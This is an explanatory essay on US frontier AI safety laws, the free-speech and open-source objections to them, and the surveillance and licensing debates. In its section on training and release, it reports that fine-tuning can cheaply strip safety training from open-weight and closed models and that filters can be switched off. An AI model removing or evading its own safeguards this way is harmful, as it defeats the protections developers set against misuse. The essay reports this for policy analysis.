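# Civil-liberties groups, open-source developers and AI safety: conflict and common ground

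## The groups involved and what frontier AI safety laws ask for

Frontier AI safety laws aim to prevent catastrophes by placing duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. California passed the first in the United States in 2025 (SB 53), and New York and Illinois followed. These laws usually define which models they cover with a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the law applies. California set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its law defines a catastrophe as an outcome that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

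AI safety groups have campaigned hardest for these laws. The laws' opponents include technology companies, open-source developers, and civil-liberties groups that have long fought companies and governments over privacy and free speech. Some of these opponents have sided with the safety groups at other times, to oppose state surveillance and to support protections for whistleblowers.

### Three constituencies, and the companies beside them

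An AI safety group is an organisation whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or the loss of human control. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, does technical research, trains researchers and advocates safety standards. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode is a small advocacy team that works directly on legislation. It was a formal sponsor of California's SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes the bill and often helps to draft it. Former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023 to influence federal policy.

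Some of the groups' funding comes from donors who share their concern about catastrophic AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the field, recommended $3 million over two years for ARI as part of its work on risks from advanced AI (*Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*). Encode names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers, and refuses money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies. Both groups also work on other issues. ARI campaigns on scams and on tools that threaten privacy, and Encode has testified before state legislatures and city councils for limits on facial recognition.

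Digital-rights groups defend civil liberties, such as speech and privacy, in technology. The main American ones here are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE). EDRi is a European network of such organisations. Some of these groups support AI regulation. In *Your Questions Answered* (2026), the ACLU's staff call for more AI law, above all for systems that screen job applicants, decide who gets benefits or misidentify suspects for the police. In *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation on track* (2025), EDRi joined a coalition of 31 organisations in complaining that almost no EU government had met its deadline for implementing the AI Act. In its *Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025), CDT told federal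 officials that American leadership in AI needs a strong governance plan.

FIRE is much more sceptical. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), it treats AI as a tool of expression like the printing press and asks legislators to begin with existing laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination. EFF wants rules that focus on who uses AI and how, with each new protection tailored to an actual problem. A good part of the conflict arises because both groups focus on what people do with a model, while frontier safety laws focus on the model itself, before anyone has misused it.

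The open-source constituency consists of people who build software that others may freely use, change and share, and of the organizations that support them. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. The Linux Foundation hosts shared software projects and has published a framework for grading how open an AI model is. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group of people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and is now a non-profit research institute with 15 staff. Safety research is one of its three lines of work, so it overlaps with the AI safety groups. It develops safeguards for downloadable models and regards the technology as potentially dangerous, but it rejects leaving the decisions to the employees of a few companies. Hugging Face runs the main website from which people download models. It is a for-profit company, and The NonProfit Times lists it among EleutherAI's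 funders, so the open-source constituency is not fully separate from the industry.

Companies and investors often make the same arguments. More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. The signatories included people from Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, EFF and CDT, as well as Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Anjney Midha of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. EFF supports openness as a matter of principle, while Meta and Mistral were also defending the way they released their own products.

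The companies also disagree with one another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favoring models that stay on the developer's servers, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favoring open ones. The division isn't strict, since OpenAI released two models for download in August 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but two business lobbies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the privacy group Oakland Privacy among the bill's supporters. These positions don't fit a division of the field into "industry and civil liberties" against "safety".

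### How developers train, release and change a model

A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or audio through the model, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In post-training, the developer refines the model, largely by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or with rewards for the answers that people prefer. At this stage the model learns its conversational manner and learns to refuse some requests, such as one for help with a pathogen. The refusals are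 stored in the same weights as everything else, so someone who can train the model further can remove them.

The developer then chooses how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or an API, a connection that other programs use. This allows the company to monitor use, block abusive requests, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek with R1, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. Whoever runs it can then switch off the company's separate filters for dangerous questions and answers.

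Fine-tuning someone else's model produces a derivative model. Many derivatives have ordinary uses, such as handling a minority language better or taking medical notes, but fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, now an old and fairly small model, for under $200 of computing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest downloadable models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem. Zhan and colleagues stripped protections from a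 closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, although a developer can shut such a service down.

A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but once weights are published, nobody can recall them. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. If the developer fixes a flaw, the corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. Licence terms do little to control how people use the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

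Open-source developers do not dispute this, but they count it as a benefit. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes the permanence of open-source permission as protection for everyone who builds on a piece of software, because the original author generally cannot take it away. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps its patients' data on site and does not depend on a supplier's goodwill. To a safety group, the same permanence means that a mistaken release cannot be undone. There is also little time to notice such a mistake, because advanced downloadable models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

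### Open-weight and open-source AI

Most of the downloadable models that people often call "open source" are more accurately called open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights, but the developer may have withheld everything else. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more in its definition of open-source AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. So that users can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

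Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition of open-source AI, because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and does not release the training code. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes with weights, data and code, but its restrictions on use are enough to exclude it. Even a licence clause against building weapons would disqualify a model.

The distinction determines who a law covers. An exemption for "open-source AI" in the strict sense would reach few of the powerful models that people download, whereas a duty that applies whenever weights are public would reach all of them. The benefits and dangers of a release also depend on which parts are public. Weights alone are enough for misuse, as well as for private use, adaptation and a lot of research. Outsiders who want to rebuild the model or check what went into it also need the data and code, which most developers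 keep private.

### What a law can require, from lightest to heaviest

1. Disclosure. The developer must publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and usually a report on each new model as well. This touches the right not to speak: FIRE objects that broad AI bills compel disclosures and interfere with editorial judgement in the design of AI.

2. Incident reports. The developer must tell the government about serious safety failures, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. This touches the privacy of users, since a company can report misuse only if it watches for it, and it fits badly with open-weight release, where the developer has no view of what users do.

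3. Whistleblower protection. The law forbids a company to punish employees who report a danger. It touches freedom of speech by enlarging it, at some cost to corporate secrecy.

4. Audits. An outside body checks whether the developer's safety practices are what it claims. This touches the open-source practice of publishing on a small budget or none, unless the law exempts small developers. Encode, in *Our values and priorities*, recounts that industry lobbied an audit clause out of SB 53 and that Encode then lobbied to restore it in Illinois, where it became law.

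5. Liability. The developer must pay when its model contributes to harm. This touches both speech and the making of derivative models: a developer who may have to answer for strangers has reason to suppress lawful answers, as FIRE warns, or to stop publishing weights. SB 53 creates no new liability for harms, according to the California State Senate press release on the bill.

6. Licensing, or a power to block release. The developer needs the government's permission before it trains or publishes a model. This touches the open-source practice of publishing without asking anyone, and it raises the problem of prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication and that American courts presume unconstitutional. Whether weights count as expression at all is a contested point.

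The order suits a company with a legal department, but for a few volunteers a compulsory audit could be a heavier burden than a remote chance of a lawsuit. Slater complains that legislators too often imagine one company that makes a product and controls both its distribution and what happens afterwards. Related bills also use two requirements that are not on the list. Know-your-customer rules require providers, for example of cloud computing, to identify their customers, and age verification rules require services to establish how old their users are. Both affect anonymity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, his testimony for FIRE to a Kentucky legislative committee, Coleman (2026) counted identity checks among the rules that courts are likely to strike down.

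Whether the three constituencies are allies or opponents on a given measure may depend on how demanding it is and who bears the duty. Slater wants obligations to follow what an actor actually knows and controls, which would make a developer answerable for its own testing but much less so for what a stranger builds from its weights. A good deal also depends on how dangerous the models are. The usual measure is marginal risk, the danger a released model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act later. Bengio and colleagues see a problem with judging each release separately, because each model may add only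 an acceptable amount of risk to the ones before it while the total keeps rising.

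## From the encryption cases of the 1990s to AI: the free-speech objection

American courts have already had to decide whether the government may demand a licence before someone publishes software. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only its intended reader can recover it. In the 1990s the United States controlled its export under the Arms Export Control Act, the same law that covered weapons. The act let the president put items on a Munitions List, and anyone who wanted to send a listed item abroad needed a licence. The list included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Because foreigners can read the internet, the government treated posting an encryption program online as exporting it.

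### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He sued under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, arguing that the licensing rules kept him from teaching Snuffle, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. A federal trial court in California sided with him, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did the same by two votes to one. The majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint without the usual protections against censorship. Judge Bright, who cast the second vote, had some doubts and accepted in a short opinion that source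 code also "has a functional purpose of controlling computers" (reprinted in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*).

The ruling lasted less than five months. The government petitioned for a rehearing, and on 30 September an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then set out to change its rules, and the larger panel never ruled. The withdrawn opinion therefore cannot be cited as binding precedent for the claim that code is speech.

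The Commerce Department told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could print his encryption program in a textbook but needed a licence to export it in electronic form, according to American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch*. A federal judge ruled against him in 1998, writing that people export encryption software overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas", as quoted in Internet Library's *Peter Junger v. William M. Daley*. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that ruling. Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. Its opinion, unlike the one in Bernstein's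 case, still stands.

Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD and not any idea it conveyed. The slogan "code is speech" is therefore accurate, but it settles much less than people who use it tend to assume.

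Several lawyers in these cases later led or represented groups that now object to AI licensing. Cohn, Tien and colleagues, in *Appellee's Response to Petition for Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, called the export controls an unconstitutional prior restraint. Two lawyers on that brief, Cindy Cohn and Shari Steele, later ran EFF, and a third, Robert Corn-Revere, represented FIRE in a 2024 case on compelled disclosure. The ACLU's Ohio branch backed Junger, and its legal director, quoted in ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, called the result a victory for programmers and for everyone who thinks that "privacy and intellectual freedom should be free from government control".

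The government had cited national security to require licences for encryption, a general-purpose technique, and a student and a law professor ended up in court over it. Open-source developers also had a practical reason to care, since they would have needed a licence to post code in their everyday work. When a safety group proposes that developers get permission before releasing model weights, EFF and many programmers see a repeat of the munitions rules.

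The comparison has limits because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, whereas the worry about a very capable model is that it could help one person kill many others. A judge could treat both as speech and still give that difference a lot of weight when deciding whether a restriction is constitutional.

### How a court tests a rule

A judge first asks whether the law regulates expression. Many laws that affect computers do not. For example, a limit on noise from a data centre does not restrict speech, even if the centre hosts a newspaper's website. If a law regulates something partly expressive, as the Sixth Circuit held source code to be, the First Amendment applies, but the government still has some room to regulate what the code or other material does.

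The judge then decides whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies because of the topic or message of the speech, or content-neutral, meaning it applies for another reason, such as the time and place, or what a program does when it runs. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

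The test a court applies depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, so the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule substantially related to it, though not the least restrictive rule available. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing mass casualties should qualify easily.

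Licensing raises a further problem, because an official can refuse permission before the speaker has said anything. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such boards only if they decided promptly, gave film-makers quick access to a court, and carried the burden of justifying a refusal. Under other cases, the licensing standards must also be clear, so that officials cannot refuse on a whim. The Bernstein majority faulted the export rules on these grounds. A content-neutral permit system, such as one for large events in a public park, needs fewer of these safeguards but still needs clear standards.

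The standard is higher still when the government tries to suppress a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Stewart asked for proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". At least one trial court has blocked the publication of technical knowledge because it was too dangerous. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that information this destructive could end the right to free speech along with the right to life. A newspaper then printed a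 letter with similar material, the government dropped the case, and no higher court reviewed the decision.

Supporters of restrictions on AI can cite *Progressive* as precedent for suppressing dangerous technical information. Opponents can point out that everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, that the information was narrow, and that the order failed within months because the material got out anyway.

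### Algorithms, weights and outputs

Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both AI safety organisations. They want to require government approval before frontier models are released. In their paper, they look for a version of that policy that would survive in court, considering each part of a model separately.

They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms for training and running a model. People write these algorithms in languages such as Python, teach them in graduate courses and argue about them. An academic who publishes an algorithm probably has a stronger claim to protection than a company that treats it as a trade secret.

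Mark and Scher think model weights probably get no free-speech protection. They reason that people don't discuss trillions of parameters one at a time, and that the numbers control a machine without conveying anything to a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the Bernstein majority declined to extend its ruling.

The paper relies heavily on this point, which is its weakest. Snuffle was source code, so the judges did not need to decide the status of object code, and their opinion was later withdrawn. The Second Circuit in *Corley* thought that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would deserve the same protection as one in English. A file doesn't lose protection just because people can't read it directly. A digital recording of a song, for example, is still protected.

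Mark and Scher also report a more fundamental objection. A government can regulate a skyscraper's lift shafts without regulating its decoration, but a language model's function is to produce expression. Critics of regulation could therefore say that a rule on the weights is a rule on everything the model might write. But someone who publishes weights also provides a working tool that can write and run code as well as explain things. A court might well treat published weights as partly expressive, as the Sixth Circuit treated source code. It would then consider what the weights do, and Mark and Scher's case for a licence would depend on the government's reasons for requiring one.

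Mark and Scher concede more on outputs. They think a person who writes a pamphlet with a chatbot is still speaking, even if the chatbot departs from the instructions. Readers have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda regardless of its authors' rights. But Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognise a model itself as a speaker, and they cite the law professor Peter Salib's article "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech".

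Mark and Scher then consider two policies. The first, classifying AI research as secret, would be a prior restraint like the one sought in the Pentagon Papers case, and they wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated the kind of destruction that would justify one. The second, licensing the release of weights or access through an API, looks more promising to them, provided the law includes the *Freedman* safeguards. They are less sure whether the safety tests behind such a licence would count as content-neutral, because some would examine a model's conduct, such as whether it schemes or seeks power, while others would examine its text, such as whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon. Mandatory safety training could also change a model's lawful answers, since developers don't fully understand its side effects. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to prepare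 for strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher believe that a licence could pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. By analogy, they argue, the government could restrict a model that would help people build biological weapons, although they concede that the risk of losing control of AI may seem too abstract to some judges. The analogy is weaker than they suggest, because the charity wanted to work directly with named terrorist groups, while someone who posts a model's weights publicly has no link to any terrorist who later downloads them.

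Mark and Scher have better support in cases on functional software. Courts have upheld restrictions on exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software and on code for making 3D-printed guns. The judges disagreed about whether the code was speech, but they accepted that the government had a substantial interest in what the code could do.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida directly considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother had sued Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which she blamed on his conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It compared its chatbots to the characters that players talk to in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights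 for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway refused. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it, according to a news report on the free-speech site of MTSU, a university in Tennessee.

The law firm's headline goes further than Judge Conway's ruling. She declined to call the output speech but left the question open, because the case was at an early stage and she was ruling only on the material before her.

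Free-speech advocates still thought the judge had gone badly wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have for decades thrown out similar lawsuits over other media. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), a filing by an outside party to advise the court, describes AI as a widely used tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. The worry is understandable, because if output had no protection at all, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise it. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that the ruling "misses the mark". A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

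These objections are strongest against claims that a chatbot conveyed a bad idea. They have less force against complaints about how a company designed and marketed a product for teenagers, and the mother's lawsuit included product-liability claims. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court resolved the matter.

### When the law makes a company speak

The Supreme Court treats compelled speech as a First Amendment problem in its own right, so a disclosure law can raise one even though it stops nobody from publishing. This matters for AI safety groups because the laws they have won rely on disclosure. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards a court might apply.

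| Standard | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule; laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws survive |

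*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer's advertisements, and for years courts applied its lenient test to many kinds of business disclosures. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices that California required in anti-abortion pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since stretched "controversial" to cover scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, although a warning about radiation from mobile phones survived in 2019.

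A California law on social media then raised the question of when a disclosure counts as commercial speech. It required large platforms to report whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech and misinformation, and what they did about each. EFF and FIRE filed amicus briefs when the platform X challenged the law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) held for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel that the reports would force companies to reveal their opinions on fraught political questions. The state had called the law a mere transparency measure, and Smith asked in reply, "transparency into what?" The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the provisions on content categories. It did not decide whether a simpler duty to publish existing terms of service was valid.

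xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has carried the argument over to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, such as the sources of the data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasons that the summaries help customers to choose between products, which makes them commercial speech, and that nothing in the law tries to steer what a model says. A customer might simply want to know whether a model had trained on medical data.

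His ruling gave California less comfort than the result suggests. Bernal seemed inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, yet he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

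Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could also undermine the safety disclosures in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That prospect has brought safety and privacy groups together. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed an amicus brief for California alongside the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which usually campaign against government and corporate surveillance. Free-speech groups disagree about disclosure rules. FIRE has objected to compelled disclosures in AI bills, while the brief described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from Columbia University's Knight Institute, a free-speech group, asks the court for a relaxed standard, arguing that transparency gives the public information that large companies now withhold.

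xAI has not stopped at California. In April 2026 it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports, and the US Justice Department later joined that suit, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026).

### One model under three rules

Suppose the law lets a company publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but makes the company pay if the model later contributes to a catastrophe. No official can block the release, so *Freedman* does not apply, though the prospect of a lawsuit can still discourage publication. The strength of a free-speech defence then depends on how the harm comes about. If a criminal uses the model to break into a water company's computers, the claim concerns what software did, and the defence looks weak. If someone reads the model's answer and makes a pathogen, the case resembles the lawsuits over books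 and films that courts have thrown out, although *Garcia* suggests that a claim about a chatbot's words can at least get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

If the company must instead publish a safety framework, it can still release whatever it likes, and its chances in court depend on how the legislature has worded the duty. A list of the tests it ran and the people who reviewed them is close to the summary of datasets that AB 2013 requires. An opinion on how likely the model is to cause a disaster, in categories chosen by the state, is closer to the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in X's case.

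SB 53 has elements of each, since the company describes its own practices but the state defines what counts as a catastrophe. A challenger could cite the glyphosate cases, because experts disagree so much about AI risk. California could answer that a company takes no side in that dispute when it describes its own procedures, which seems right. A loss might also do only limited damage to the law, since in X's case the court blocked only the offending provisions and left a lower court to decide whether the rest could stand without them.

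A requirement to get a licence before publishing weights is the most vulnerable of the three to a free-speech challenge. It can stop a publication before anyone has suffered harm, and if weights count as expression, the government has to justify each refusal. A developer may not have to wait for a refusal, because courts let people challenge a licensing law in advance if it gives officials too much discretion. The government could win early by persuading a judge that weights are purely functional. If it can't, its best chance is a licence that depends on what the model can do when it runs, with published tests, a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge.

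Even a carefully designed licensing scheme would be hard to defend in some cases. An agency that refuses to license a model because it explains virology too well has based its decision on content, and must show that the refusal serves its purpose. If a comparable model is already available for download, the agency will struggle to show that the refusal protects anyone. The government was in much the same position in 1979 when it dropped its case against *The Progressive*.

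## 2019 to 2023: The charge that AI safety means surveillance and central control

The government could have made the court order against *The Progressive* effective only by finding and stopping everyone else who was working out how a hydrogen bomb works. Many opponents of frontier AI laws think controls on AI would lead to similar policing. They expect the government to monitor what people do with their computers, and a few licensed companies to let everyone else use AI only on their terms. Some well-known writing on catastrophic risk gives them grounds for this.

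### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long or confiscate every pane of glass. He thinks people would support drastic measures once a few cities had been destroyed.

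Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

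Bostrom discusses two general remedies: policing that can intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction, and global governance that can make every state take part. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look at whatever it flags. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He writes that if a single biological attack could kill billions, a state that refused such safeguards because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

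These passages sound worse alone than in the paper. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he does not say whether the surveillance would be worth having. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that the wrong ideology could permanently capture a world government. Even a system that stayed switched off would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests a design in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and each official sees only the information they need.

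He also argues for starting early. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, and a carefully designed system might pre-empt a worse one that a government built hastily in a crisis. Civil libertarians have most reason to reject this argument, because it justifies building the system before anyone has shown a need for it.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument doesn't require many, since one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. But his case for watching everyone also requires that the ingredients be widely available, and he accepts that restricting access to materials works well against some threats. Bostrom's paper isn't mainly about AI, and it leaves open whether the ingredients of a dangerous model are easy to get, like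 glass, or can be restricted, like plutonium.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

In 2023 several prominent people asked Congress to license AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked for a licensing regime, and that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one with powers to audit applicants. Matheny's proposal would have directly affected open weights, because he wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

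*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes how licensing might work. A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a frontier model widely, and would get one by showing that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. The developer might also need a development licence before training a model, and getting one could depend on its security against theft and its risk assessment. The paper argues for this second licence because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. It compares the licence to the rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

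The proposal reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and acknowledged that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could be too burdensome. It warned that regulation can strengthen established companies and that an agency without expertise can fall under the influence of the industry it regulates. Its remedies included subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs with companies they had overseen.

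### The critics' argument

Put as a chain of premises, the civil-libertarian objection runs like this:

1. A dangerous AI capability will sooner or later be within reach of anyone with a computer, because models are files that people can copy and training keeps getting cheaper.
2. To stop everyone from using that capability, a government must watch everyone who computes.
3. Governments, or their successors, will abuse the means of watching.
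4. If the law limits powerful AI to a few licensed firms, those firms and the officials who license them gain power over everyone else.

Critics conclude that controls on who may develop AI could do more harm than the AI itself. Some worry mainly about the danger from licensed firms, which would exist even without surveillance of private computers. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. Thomas raised the same worry in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023).

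*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the fullest version of this charge. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, began the essay as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors, he noted, had connections to OpenAI and Google. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against misuse, any more than they can make a pen that won't write a blackmail letter. In his view, a regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which would make them extremely powerful if AI becomes extremely powerful.

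Howard argues that everyone who wants power then has a reason to get the full model too. Some will steal it or bribe an employee, and others will spend the roughly $100 million that training one cost in 2023. He thinks limits on computing won't stop them, because volunteers could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, the same kind of hardware that trains models. So the government would have to put monitoring into every chip. He quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who had studied such monitoring and concluded that exhaustive enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit called ethically unacceptable. Howard replies that the rules wouldn't work without this surveillance. He also thinks a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

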